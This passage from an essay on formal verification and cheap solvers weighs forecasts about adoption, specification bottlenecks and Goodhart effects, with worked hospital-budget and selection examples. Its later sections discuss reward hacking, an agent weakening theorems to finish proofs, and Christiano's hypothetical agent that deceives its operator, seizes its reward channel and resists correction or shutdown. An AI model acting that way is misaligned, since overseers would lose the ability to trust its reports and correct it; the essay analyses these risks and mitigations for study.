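A more recent case is Cedar, an AWS engine that applies access rules to decide whether a cloud user may see or change something. As de Moura describes in *Lean*, AWS doesn't release a new version of Cedar unless its formal model and proofs are up to date. Every night, about 100 million random tests compare the model with the Rust code that customers use.

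In most of these cases people already had something close to a formal statement, such as a cost to minimize or a rule about who may open a file. Where they didn't, they sometimes changed the problem to suit the solver. Sellmann, in INFORMS's *Beyond the Bounds* (2026), complains that software vendors "massage real-world problems" until they fit solvers built for linear relationships and known quantities. He says this is why operations research, the field that applies such methods to business decisions, has had little influence on senior managers. Sellmann runs a company that sells an alternative, but his point is a serious one for the forecast, because a firm can formalize more of its work and still be solving a simplified version of its problem.

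Verified software is the most discouraging precedent. People who adopt an already verified program don't have to write the proof, so if writing proofs were the main obstacle, such programs should be popular. A Strange Attractor finds that few people use them. Researchers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified program for secure internet connections, but unverified OpenSSL is far more common. The seL4 kernel and CompCert, a verified compiler, seem limited to a few safety-critical uses. Applications written for OpenSSL would need rewriting to use miTLS, and code compiled with CompCert can run more slowly.

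Cheap solvers may avoid part of this problem by letting people verify the software they already use, so that they don't have to switch to a new program to benefit from proofs. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), for instance, Claude proved security properties of 123 existing open-source libraries.

### Objections

Requirements often change faster than anyone can formalize them. A solver can repair a proof after the code changes, but it can't detect that customers now want something different. This is less of a problem when only the implementation changes. Microsoft's engineers keep rewriting parts of SymCrypt, the company's main cryptographic library, to suit particular processors, and de Moura says the proofs adapt to these rewrites. Making an encryption routine faster doesn't change what it has to compute. In a new shopping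 app, by contrast, many changes are to what the app is supposed to do, and each may require a new specification.

Lorica sees a possible advantage in having a machine check the code against a formal specification at every change. Written requirements tend to drift from the code because nothing forces people to update them. The machine check would reveal a mismatch immediately, but the team would still have to find time to resolve it.

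Size is a separate problem. A Strange Attractor estimates, largely from seL4 data, that proof effort grows with the square of the amount of code. If 10,000 lines take 20 person-years, 100,000 lines would take 2,000. Proving ten separate parts of 10,000 lines each would take only 200, so the effort required depends heavily on whether the proofs can be combined.

De Moura argues that they can if each part comes with a proof against a shared specification. But someone has to write that specification, including everything each part assumes about the others. The proof that seL4 keeps programs' information separate, for example, assumes that whoever sets up the system has turned off all interrupts except the timer's. It also establishes very little about information that leaks through timing.

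A test of lean-zip shows how a missing assumption can cause a bug. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, by kirancodes, describes how an AI agent ran the program more than 105 million times, looking for inputs that would break it. The agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it found one in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs.

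To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes. A 64-bit number wraps round to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so a request for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes reserved only 23. A 156-byte archive file could trigger the error if it recorded that size for its contents. lean-zip's archive reader passed the size on without checking it, and nobody had proved anything about the reader. A proof about the runtime would have needed an upper limit on n, and a proof about the archive reader would then have had to show that the reader respected that limit. Someone would have had to write the limit down for the two proofs to combine.

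Finally, most software doesn't need a guarantee of correctness. If a recipe app occasionally shows the wrong photograph, the loss may be less than the cost of even a cheap specification. One reply is that formalizing can be useful without a complete proof. Lorica reports that Boris Cherny, who leads the coding tool Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Claude to apply formal methods to a toolkit for building AI applications. A few prompts led to 16 proposed fixes. This found bugs with very little effort, though it didn't show that the toolkit was correct.

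Another reply is that some properties need almost no specification work, because the same statement applies to every program. One is that a program never reads or writes memory outside the space reserved for it. A Strange Attractor attributes 70% of security vulnerabilities to memory errors. But rewriting a program in Rust rules out most of these errors without a separate proof, which may be enough for many teams.

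### Adoption in 2026

The price of proving things about small programs has already fallen sharply. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), a post on a programmer's blog, describes a decompressor that the programmer wrote in Lean. Several language models could prove that its decoding tables always had the right size and never led to an invalid entry, along with two other properties. This took about 20 minutes and a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. De Moura's *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (2026) reports a larger demonstration, in which ten AI agents built a small programming language with 52 proved theorems in a weekend, and de Moura wrote none of the code.

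ImperialViolet's author expects proofs like these to be routine in 2027, but says people have used them little in everyday software. The effort needed for proofs may grow too quickly as systems get larger, and changing one precise definition can force changes in everything that depends on it. The author also tried to verify optimized machine code with help from several models, but couldn't get beyond tiny functions.

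The organizations that have gone further mostly work on security. Microsoft is verifying SymCrypt as its engineers write it. Lean FRO (2026), which develops Lean, has joined the messaging service Signal and the Beneficial AI Foundation in a project to verify Signal's protocol and the Rust code that implements it. *The Growing Use of Formal Verification in Software Security Audits* (2026), by Least Authority, which sells such audits, reports that formal methods are becoming more common in audits as AI tools improve. In security work, a failure can be very expensive and the core requirements change slowly, so the break-even rule would predict early adoption.

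Elsewhere the evidence is limited. Lorica wrote in November 2026 that most engineering teams were not ready to verify whole applications, and recommended starting with bug-finding. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for a verification company, say that cheaper proofs have let them attempt projects that were out of reach a few years ago.

There doesn't seem to be a 2026 survey of how many engineering teams write formal specifications. De Moura counted more than 8,000 GitHub projects containing Lean code and more than 200,000 people who had installed Lean's programming tools. But according to ImperialViolet, people use Lean mainly for mathematics, so these figures are weak evidence of how many engineers write specifications.

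## The forecast that stating the problem will remain the limit

A solver that supplied the proofs would have saved the developers of seL4 most of their work, but they would still have had to decide what the kernel should do. According to the second forecast, when problems become easy to solve, the difficulty generally moves to stating them, where a better solver helps much less.

Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence for Science*, make this argument about research. Their "easy problem", which may still take years of engineering, is to optimize something after a scientist has specified the inputs, the outputs and a way to score the result. The "hard problem" is coming up with the problem. Scientists have to decide which phenomena a theory should explain and what existing knowledge it should be consistent with, and they often revise both after realizing they posed the wrong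 problem.

One of their examples is the discovery of oxygen. Eighteenth-century chemists knew that lead gained weight when they heated it slowly, yet the accepted theory held that a heated metal gave off a substance called phlogiston. STAHLp, a program from 1986, seems to solve the puzzle. It starts from two statements: mercury consists of calx (now called mercury oxide) and phlogiston, and calx breaks down into mercury and a gas. Together they imply that calx breaks down into calx, phlogiston and gas, and cancelling the calx leaves phlogiston and gas appearing out of nothing. The program looks for the smallest repair and adds the gas to the mercury in the first statement, so that mercury needs the gas, now called oxygen, to become calx.

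Battleday and Gershman object that the programmers had already done the hard part by picking two statements out of a mass of conflicting observations and allowing a gas to be an ingredient. Most chemists in continental Europe did not think that air entered chemical combinations. Antoine Lavoisier had to widen the definition of chemistry to include air, and then measure it, before he could require the weights on both sides of a reaction to balance. A machine could apply that test only after Lavoisier had changed what chemists counted as part of a reaction.

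Protein folding is a more recent example. The original problem was to explain how a chain of amino acids folds into its working shape. A chain of N amino acids has roughly 8ᴺ possible shapes, or about 10⁹⁰ for a chain of 100. AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's prediction system, predicts only the final shape, which researchers can score against shapes measured in the laboratory. It cut the average error from 0.3 to 0.1 nanometres, which was precise enough for biologists to use. But it has no model of the folding process, and Battleday and Gershman say this leaves it weak on antibodies and on the effects of new mutations.

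They credit much of AlphaFold2's success to the choice of problem, probably too much. Researchers had held a regular contest in predicting proteins' final shapes since 1994, so the easier problem was available for about 25 years before anyone had a good enough solver.

### Problems that start without a definition

Half a century earlier, in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, listed six features of a well-structured problem. One is a definite test that a machine can apply to any proposed solution. Another, for problems that involve acting on the outside world, is that the solver has a completely accurate description of that world. Simon found that even chess does not fully meet these criteria. A best move exists in principle, but no program can compute it. Programs instead maximize an approximate score, and a high-scoring move may still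 lose the game. He concluded that problems become well structured only "in the process of being prepared for the problem solvers".

Simon's main example is an architect designing a house. The client supplies the size of the family and a budget, which Simon says the architect will multiply by 1.5 or 2 before accepting. Most other requirements come up during the work. When the architect gets to the heating, the task is well defined, because the system has to keep the house at 70°F when it is −5°F outside, given how fast the walls lose heat. The house as a whole is never defined that way, and a good solution for the heating may spoil an earlier solution for another part of the design.

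An architect can ask the client what they want, but in social policy the people affected want different things. *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) called such problems "wicked". A solver could find the best route for a motorway under any given weighting of travel time, cost and noise, but residents and drivers disagree about the weighting. Rittel and Webber thought it made no sense to speak of optimal solutions here unless someone first imposed severe qualifications.

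### A proof about a model

On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. Officers discounted the warning, partly because the Soviet leader was in New York. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, asked whether a proof that the warning program was correct would have prevented the false alarm.

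Smith argued that people write both a program and its specification in terms of a simplified model of the world, and that a proof can show that the program meets the specification but not that the model matches the world. If the designers' model leaves out the moon, so will the specification and the program, and the program will still match the specification. Smith wanted computer scientists to describe what such proofs establish as "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

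He also showed how hard it is to write down even a simple intention. Suppose the specification for a factoring program requires it to take a number C and find A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, the program may return 1 and 14. If the author rules out 1, it may return −1 and −14. A specification can also be too strict in one way and too loose in another. Smith imagined ordering a refrigerator that always stays between 3 and 6°C inside. A good refrigerator would fail if a customer put a working toaster in it, but one that threw projectiles across the kitchen could meet the specification.

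In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer claimed that verifying programs was impossible in principle. Barwise explains Fetzer's reasoning in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. People can prove things about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, but a running program is a physical process, and knowledge of physical processes comes from experience and is never certain. Fetzer concluded that a proof can't guarantee what a computer will do.

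Barwise replied that the same is true of all applied mathematics. A theorem about a model is useful if people have good evidence that the model fits, and models of computers fit better than most because people designed the machines. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) thinks the argument works only against someone who wants to give up testing. The seL4 developers still test the code that was assumed to be correct in the proof, the kernel's speed, how it works with other software, and whether its interface is the one they intended. Paulson adds that, on the evidence so far, people don't find bugs in the verified parts of such systems.

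Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, offers a shorter refutation. Every program meets a specification with no requirements, and the proof takes one step. So verification is possible, though this example also shows that a valid proof can establish very little.

Fetzer's gap between program and machine turned out to be narrow for digital computers, but Smith's gap between model and world is much wider for a radar station. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, quoted by the blogger egdaylight, says virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements. If she is right, proving that programs meet their requirements would prevent very few of these accidents.

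### A scale of formalizability

These arguments apply much more to some tasks than to others. Tasks can be placed on a four-step scale by what a check can establish.

| Step | What it means to pass the check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact statement | The answer is right | A theorem |
| Trusted model | The answer will work unless something unusual happens | Digital logic |
| Approximate model or proxy | The answer is worth trying | A drug's binding strength |
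| No agreed criterion | There is no check to pass | A good research question |

Three questions place a task on the scale:

1. Is there any result, from a program or an experiment, that competent people would accept as settling whether an answer is good? If not, the task has no agreed criterion.
2. Can a program get that result by calculation alone? If so, the task has an exact statement.
3. If not, a program can only predict the result from a model. When an answer passes the check and then fails in use, do people look for a defect, or did they expect some failures? If they look for a defect, they have a trusted model. If they expected failures, the model is approximate.

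An engineer whose verified circuit gives a wrong output suspects a faulty chip, but it is common for a molecule to bind to its target as strongly as calculated and still do nothing for patients.

One project can include tasks from several steps. Donaldson is now working on Keystone, a project to verify the software that serves language models to many users at once. He likes it because a model's next word is a well-defined mathematical function of its weights and the preceding text. A trusted model can be used to check whether the fast software computes that function, but there is often no agreed criterion for whether the resulting paragraph is good advice.

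The scale measures how much a passed check is worth, assuming the author asked for the right thing. Factoring can be stated exactly, but the author in Smith's example still stated it wrong twice.

### How much faster a project can go

Suppose that a project takes time T and that solving formally specified problems takes up a share f of it. If solving becomes free, the remaining work takes (1 − f)T. The project therefore speeds up by a factor of

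T / (1 − f)T = 1/(1 − f)

If solving becomes s times faster instead of instantaneous, the overall speedup is 1/((1 − f) + f/s), where f is the fraction of the original time spent on solving. Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law.

| Share f spent on solving | Speedup if solving is 10 times faster | Speedup if solving is free |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 10 |
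| 0.99 | 9.2 | 100 |

A tenfold improvement in solving provides nearly all the gain that a perfect solver would if solving is 30% of the work, but less than half of it if solving is 99%.

The seL4 kernel took 22.8 person-years, 20 of which went into proofs and proof tools. If solvers eliminated those 20 person-years, the project would speed up by a factor of 8.1. But if a tenth of the 11 person-years spent on the proof itself went into correcting the specification, which people would still have to do, the remaining work rises from 2.8 to 3.9 person-years and the speedup falls to 5.8. The larger the share of a project that solvers eliminate, the more a given amount of remaining work reduces the speedup.

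The formula also assumes that people state each problem once and solve it once. Suppose stating a scheduling problem takes ten days and computing each schedule takes another ten. An instant solver would halve the time needed for one schedule. If people need twenty schedules from the same statement, it would cut the time from 210 days to 10, a factor of 21. Simon made a related point against people who thought structuring a problem was the real work. He argued that if they were right, only the first in a series of similar tasks would present a problem at all. An instant solver would make that true. The second forecast is therefore strongest for one-off work, such as most research, and weakest for routine planning.

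The formula also omits projects that nobody would have started when solvers were slower, such as a weekly production plan that would have taken a month to calculate.

### The argument in 2026

Gavran (2026) applies similar reasoning to software companies in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*. He argues that once AI writes programs very quickly, all further gains will come from making sure the programs are correct. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for Runtime Verification, think the same shift has now happened within verification. In their view, AI does much of the proof work, so the bottleneck is choosing what to prove, under what assumptions and about which model.

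They give the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at the same time. Someone has to decide whether to prove that the queue never corrupts memory, that items leave in the order they arrived, or that one stalled part can't hold up all the others. Someone also has to decide whether memory can run out and which operations are indivisible. Different choices give different theorems, and AI might prove any of them even if nobody has chosen the one that matters.

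Tolmach and Klaus divide what can go wrong into two parts. One is that "the model is not the code". When an AI describes a program in a formal language, the description is an interpretation. For example, an AI-written model of ZooKeeper, which coordinates groups of servers, kept old votes that the real program overwrites. Engineers can largely eliminate such mismatches mechanically, by translating the program with a tool proved correct or by testing the model against the program on random inputs, as AWS does for Cedar.

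The other is that "the spec is not the intent". A theorem can be true but useless, for example because its assumptions can never all hold. An AI agent rewarded for finished proofs may weaken the theorem when it should report a bug. There is no mechanical fix like the one for models, because the intent is not written down in a form that a machine could compare with the specification. Fedorin (2026) argues in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* that whether a specification serves its purpose usually depends on the outside world, and so is no longer a directly technical matter.

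Intentions also change. *Who Keeps the Spec Honest?* (Eisele, 2026) describes changing a time limit in a shopping-cart design from 30 to 90 days. Every requirement was still linked to its tests, and the tests still passed, because nobody had updated what they checked.

Runtime Verification sells the expertise that Tolmach and Klaus describe as scarce, but people without a commercial interest have held the same view. In 1979, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that complex specifications and inevitable change were obstacles to verification. Donaldson thinks their argument about change would be much weaker if AI can keep repairing proofs as programs change. However, repairing proofs does not make specifications less complex.

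### Drifting towards questions with a check

Cheap solvers could also change which questions people ask. Suppose a biologist can spend a year either on a question with no agreed criterion for a correct answer or on questions whose answers a machine can check. If a solver makes the checkable questions ten times faster to answer, the biologist can answer ten of them in that year, which makes sense even if each is only a fifth as important. If most of the field makes the same choice, questions without an agreed criterion may go unstudied, even when they are important.

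Battleday and Gershman point out that a good adviser teaches students which problems matter and what counts as an explanation. Fewer students would learn this if most projects came with a predefined score. Sellmann complains that software vendors reshape business problems to fit their solvers, which suggests that work is drifting toward what solvers can handle in at least one field, but there seems to be little direct evidence of how large the drift is. Solvers could also have the opposite effect, because researchers who get checkable answers with little effort have more time for the rest of their work.

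### Moving a task up the scale

The main reply to the forecast is that a task's place on the scale can change. Lavoisier changed it in chemistry by giving chemists a way to check their accounts of reactions. Computer engineers changed it in their field by altering the machine instead of the description. They built circuits that treat one range of voltages as 0 and another as 1, so that simple logic describes them well.

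The proxy for a task can also improve while the task itself stays the same. In 1973 Simon wrote of the "modest ability" of the best chess programs. Programs now beat every human player, and they still choose moves by an approximate score. Their developers could keep improving the score because every game ends in a result that anyone can see on the board, whereas drug developers may wait years for the equivalent result.

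AI may also take over some of the work of stating problems. It already drafts specifications, though they often misstate what was intended. Battleday and Gershman wrote in 2024 that only humans could solve the hard problem, but they mentioned a system called the AI Scientist that generated its own ideas for machine-learning research. Most of the ideas were small changes to known methods or new combinations of them.

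Simon expected computers to handle ill-structured problems without fundamentally new techniques. In his account, an architect designing a house alternates between solving a small, well-defined piece and recalling further requirements from memory. A language model trained on building codes and house plans could plausibly supply many of those requirements. The client doesn't have to write the specification either. Simon remarked that the more distinguished the architect, the less the client should expect to provide the constraints.

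Using AI to draft specifications helps less with what Rittel and Webber called wicked problems. An AI system can draft ten specifications for a motorway, but the residents and the drivers still have to agree on one.

Fast solvers do help people find some of their own mistakes. Anyone who runs Smith's factoring program on 14 and gets 1 and 14 will see at once that the specification failed to rule out trivial factors, and trying again takes little effort. This works when people can recognize a wrong answer. The designers of the Thule system had no wrong answer to examine until the rising moon set off a false alarm.

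## The forecast that stronger solvers make specification errors more harmful

A specification error as easy to spot as the one in Smith's factoring program does little harm. According to the third forecast, errors will do more harm as solvers improve, because a weak solver may never reach the answers that exploit an error, while a strong one will find them if they score well.

### A hospital budget

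Suppose a hospital divides ten units of money between treatment (x) and cleaning (y). The true value of a budget is √x + √y, so each extra unit spent on either does less good than the one before. The hospital currently spends 2 units on treatment and 8 on cleaning, and its specification rewards only x.

| Treatment x (the score) | Cleaning y | True value, √x + √y | True value with logarithms, ln x + ln y |
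|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 3.26 | −2.30 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | falls without limit |

A weak solver that stops at x = 5 helps the hospital, even though the specification ignores cleaning. One that reaches x = 8 leaves the hospital only as well off as it was at the start, and a perfect solver leaves it worse off. The score rises throughout, so managers who watch only the score see steady progress.

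The size of the loss depends on how much the missing item matters when there is very little of it. If the true value uses square roots, the hospital loses about a quarter of its starting value. If it uses logarithms, every tenfold cut in cleaning lowers the value by about another 2.3, and the loss has no limit. If the true value were x + y, every split of the budget would be worth 10 and the error would be harmless.

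The starting point matters too. If the hospital began at x = 6, every improvement in the score would do harm, so even a weak solver would do some harm, though less than a strong one.

### The theorem on omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this result. In their model a person cares about L attributes of the world, but the proxy objective mentions only some of them. A solver changes the world step by step, within a limit on resources, and pushes the proxy as high as it will go. The theorem says that for any level of true value, however low, the world ends up at or below that level if these conditions hold:

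- True value and resource use both rise continuously with every attribute.
- The states that are affordable and worth at least a given amount always form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.
- The solver finishes the job, and nobody stops it or changes the proxy.

The logarithmic hospital meets these conditions if each attribute is the logarithm of the money spent on it. The square-root hospital fails the third, because spending on cleaning can't go below zero and a budget without cleaning is still worth 3.16. When the second condition holds, the usual reason is diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommendation system that affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Whichever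 two of the four they included in the proxy, total value eventually fell below its starting level.

The theorem describes the end of the process but doesn't establish how strong a solver has to be before the losses begin. It also assumes that the solver can keep trading one attribute for another.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study fixed objectives that judge only outcomes. They find conditions under which a capable enough system causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe. For example, a robot with random settings falls over, while a superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the world to achieve it. The result depends on nearly all possible outcomes being much worse than the present one, which is more plausible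 for a system that can reshape a society than for a program that plans delivery routes.

### Choosing the highest score

Errors in measurement cause a different problem, because choosing the design with the highest score also selects for lucky errors. This happens even if the test is unbiased for any single design. Suppose N designs are equally good, and a test scores each with a random error that has a standard deviation of one unit. The top score will overstate the winner's quality by about 1.5 units on average if N is 10, 3.2 if N is 1,000 and 4.9 if N is 1,000,000. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

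The disappointment shrinks when the options differ in true value. In Smith and Winkler's example with three options, it is 0.85 when all three are equally good, 0.54 when their true values are one unit apart, and 0.07 when they are three units apart. The last two figures are from the 2007 correction, which replaced those published a year earlier.

Searching through more designs still leads to a better choice, despite the curse. If true quality and error both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, the best-scoring of ten designs has a true quality about 1.1 units above average, and the best-scoring of a million is about 3.4 above. Their scores, however, are about twice as far above average as their true quality. The harm comes when people rely on the score, for example by trimming a safety margin because the winning design tested so well. Smith and Winkler recommend discounting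 high estimates using prior knowledge of how much the options vary. In this example, that means halving each score's distance above the average.

### Scores that fail at the extremes

The greater danger is a score that measures quality accurately for ordinary designs but not for unusual ones. Suppose a simulator measures quality perfectly, except that one design in 10,000 triggers a bug and scores 100 regardless of its quality. True quality again follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

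| Designs tried | Chance that at least one triggers the bug | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.4 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 0 |

An engineer who tested this simulator with a weak solver would probably conclude that it was reliable. A strong solver that runs a million trials picks a design no better than one chosen at random. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, lists four ways a proxy can fail and suggests that they tend to appear one after another as optimization gets stronger, starting with selection on noise.

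Whether more optimization helps or hurts therefore depends largely on how common very large errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, find that bell-curve errors weaken the link between score and goal only very slowly. But if very large errors are common enough compared with very large differences in true value, chasing higher scores eventually does harm. Their rough rule for such errors is that a score whose correlation with the goal is 0.9 may be unsafe for selecting any group smaller than the top 49%, and that selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

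Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, reach a similar conclusion about the learned scores that companies use to train language models. More optimization keeps producing better results if large errors in the score are rare and unrelated to true value, but if large errors are common, the trained model can earn an enormous score and be no more useful than the original. Large errors seemed to be rare in the two learned scores they examined, though they doubt that real errors are unrelated to true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, find that a relationship between error and true value doesn't change the nature of the effect as long as extreme values of both are rare.

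Some errors are harmless at any level of optimization. As Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a score that is always too high by the same amount still ranks every answer correctly. Other errors look small but do great damage. Suppose a project earns 100 points each time it finishes and, by mistake, 5 points for every day it spends at the last stage before finishing. If getting back to that stage after finishing takes a year, the highest-scoring plan is to stay there and never finish. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an example with this structure.

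Optimizing a wrong reward more strongly does harm in some experiments and not in others. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, optimized wrong rewards in thousands of small simulated worlds. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization increased. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports the same pattern when language models optimize a learned score. More data can postpone the fall, but it takes much more. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, estimate that the useful amount of optimization grows with the logarithm of the number of human judgments behind the score. Doubling the useful amount from its level at a thousand judgments would therefore take roughly a million.

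A stronger AI model may also be better at working out what the author meant. In *SpecBench* (2026), a test of coding agents, stronger models had a smaller gap between their scores on visible and hidden tests, though the gap never closed. This is evidence against the simplest version of the forecast, in which every improvement in a solver makes specification errors more harmful. It is weaker evidence about search algorithms, which get stronger without learning anything about their users' intentions.

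### Passing a check and topping a ranking

The missing butter limit in the cake problem pushed the solver toward answers that broke the limit, but the missing border in the map problem had no such effect. In a satisfaction problem like the map, the danger is false assurance, as when people stop testing a program because it has passed a formal check.

Solver strength still matters, because people use strong solvers on hard problems. Suppose a solver tries candidates at random, and one candidate in a million passes the check only by exploiting a gap. If one candidate in a thousand is a proper solution, 99.9% of the answers that pass are proper. On a harder problem, where only one candidate in a billion is a proper solution, 99.9% of the passing answers exploit the gap. A weak solver that can try 10,000 candidates will almost always return nothing on the harder problem, so its user at least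 learns that the problem is difficult. A solver that can try a billion will return an answer, which will nearly always exploit the gap.

The extreme case is a specification that no proper answer can meet, such as a false theorem with a badly written definition. Every proof that passes then depends on the mistake in the definition. Raising the pass mark on a scored test has a similar effect. Kwa and colleagues show that if large scoring errors are common enough, answers that score above a very high threshold are no better on average than answers chosen without looking at the score.

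A problem can also combine the two kinds. Finding the fastest program that meets a specification is an optimization problem, and the solver can worsen anything the specification leaves out, such as memory use, to gain speed.

### An agent built from two calls to Opt

The hospital's managers could fix their specification by adding cleaning. Christiano used Opt, his imaginary box that finds the highest-scoring input to any program, to describe an agent whose error is harder to fix. Its designer would:

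1. collect data from many sensors, including a channel that carries the agent's reward;
2. call Opt to find a program M that predicts the data well;
3. call Opt again to find a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that earns a high reward when it interacts with M.

Suppose an operator judges the agent's work each day and types in a number. M predicts these numbers, not the quality of the work. It predicts high numbers for good work, but also for deceiving the operator or taking over the keyboard. The second call returns the policy with the highest total. A weaker search would probably find a policy of doing good work, because a plan to take over the keyboard has many steps and most versions of it fail.

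Christiano wrote that if the agent plans far ahead and its reward channel is hard to influence, it "may competently acquire influence" to earn more reward. The difficulty probably matters because the agent might need money, allies or control over the guards to capture a well-guarded channel, such as a keyboard, but could capture a poorly guarded one with little effort. Rohin Shah's summary in a comment on the post was more definite, saying that the agent will try to seize control of the reward channel.

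The argument holds only if M is right about actions that nobody has tried. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that when there are very many policies, an imperfect world model will almost always rank some pair of them in the wrong order. So the second call might return a plan that works only inside M, and the agent would fail to take control, perhaps doing damage in the attempt. But the proof shows only that a misranked pair exists, and M could still be right about the policies near the top.

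Buck's remedy of searching for bad behaviour before running the policy needs a program that can recognize it. Ofer, another commenter, doubted that anyone could write one. Such a program would itself be a specification, and it could also have gaps.

### Stopping short of the maximum

If extreme optimization causes the harm, optimizing less could reduce it. The hospital gains if its solver stops anywhere between 2 and 8, but managers who knew those limits would already know that cleaning matters.

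Karwowski and colleagues found a rule that needs less knowledge. Given an upper bound on how far the proxy differs from the true reward, it stops the solver before any true reward consistent with that bound could start to fall. The rule prevented the fall in all their experiments, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the bound is too small, the rule may fail to prevent the fall.

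Jessica Taylor proposed *quantilizing*, in which a system starts from a trusted range of actions, such as those a person might take, and picks at random from the top 10% by score (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). No action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was, so a one-in-a-million disaster becomes at most a one-in-100,000 disaster. The risk still builds up over repeated choices. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, adds that the guarantee is useful only if there is a limit to how much good the unstated part of the goal can do. Quantilizers beat full optimization in all three of Carey's simulated tasks, but clearly beat plain imitation of people in only one.

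Quantilizing is least useful on the problems for which people most want a strong solver. If a person would find a valid proof once in a billion attempts, picking from the top 1% of attempts would almost never produce one. Picking from the top billionth would, but it could make a disaster a billion times as likely as it would be in a person's own attempt.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, expects that limiting the amount of optimization would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. It presents limiting how far ahead a system plans as more promising. This second limit would give Christiano's agent less reason to seize the keyboard, because the benefits come late, but it would also rule out rewarding the agent for useful results that take years to appear.

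### Adding constraints

The hospital could require some minimum spending on cleaning, but a minimum that is too low would only limit the damage. If the minimum is 1, the solver chooses x = 9, and the budget is worth 4.00, still less than at the start. The minimum has to be 2 for the hospital to break even.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider the strictest version, which freezes every attribute the proxy omits. If the proxy measures the value of the remaining attributes correctly, any gain in the score is a real gain. But the hospital has already spent its whole budget, so with cleaning frozen at 8 the solver can't improve anything. Freezing also requires protecting attributes that the specification's author may never have thought of, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call fundamentally difficult.

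*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) argues that the number of things that can go wrong grows with the combinations of tools an AI agent can use, while checking effort grows at most in proportion to the number of tools. In the paper's model, the share of quality that anyone checks falls towards zero as agents get more tools.

### Repairing the specification after each failure

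Engineers already fix specifications when they see a bad result. This amounts to counterexample-guided synthesis in which the counterexamples come from the real world. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular updates to the specification can keep true value rising if the person always rewards the attributes that matter most at that moment. In the hospital example, that means rewarding treatment until x reaches 5 and then switching the solver off.

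The proof assumes that the solver wastes nothing and changes the world only a little between updates. A perfect solver could go from x = 2 to x = 10 before anyone checked. The person must also be able to change the objective or switch the solver off, but Christiano's agent would have a reason to prevent that if an update would reduce its reward.

Repair works well when a failure happens in a simulator and wastes only a few minutes, but badly when a bridge collapses or nobody notices the failure. Wahi also points out that after a repair, the solver optimizes the new score. If many gaps remain, each repair may only lead the solver to exploit whichever other gap raises that score most.

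### Keeping solvers to narrow formal domains

People could restrict strong solvers to problems such as proving theorems or checking that two circuits are equivalent. A program that outputs a proof has no reward channel to capture, and its specification doesn't refer to the outside world. Limiting the policies a system can choose from also helps in theory. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) shows that when a system can choose any policy, a useful proxy is completely safe from exploitation only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true goal does. When the system chooses from a finite list of policies, other safe proxies can exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* finds no matching guarantee when the error is in the model of the world.

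Restricting solvers to narrow domains doesn't prevent false assurance, since a theorem about a circuit can still contain the wrong definition. It also rules out much of what people want from solvers. A company that restricted its solver to proofs couldn't use it to choose drugs or run a power grid, while a competitor might use its own solver for such tasks. And people often use answers from a narrow domain outside it. If a factory builds a chip from a layout that a solver optimized, the chip will have any flaws in the layout that the score didn't measure.

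## Mathematics, where solving became cheap first

Pure mathematics is one of the narrowest formal domains. In 2026, AI systems began solving its open problems by the hundred, at prices a university department could afford. Mathematics is so far the best test of all three forecasts.

### 372 problems out of 4,000

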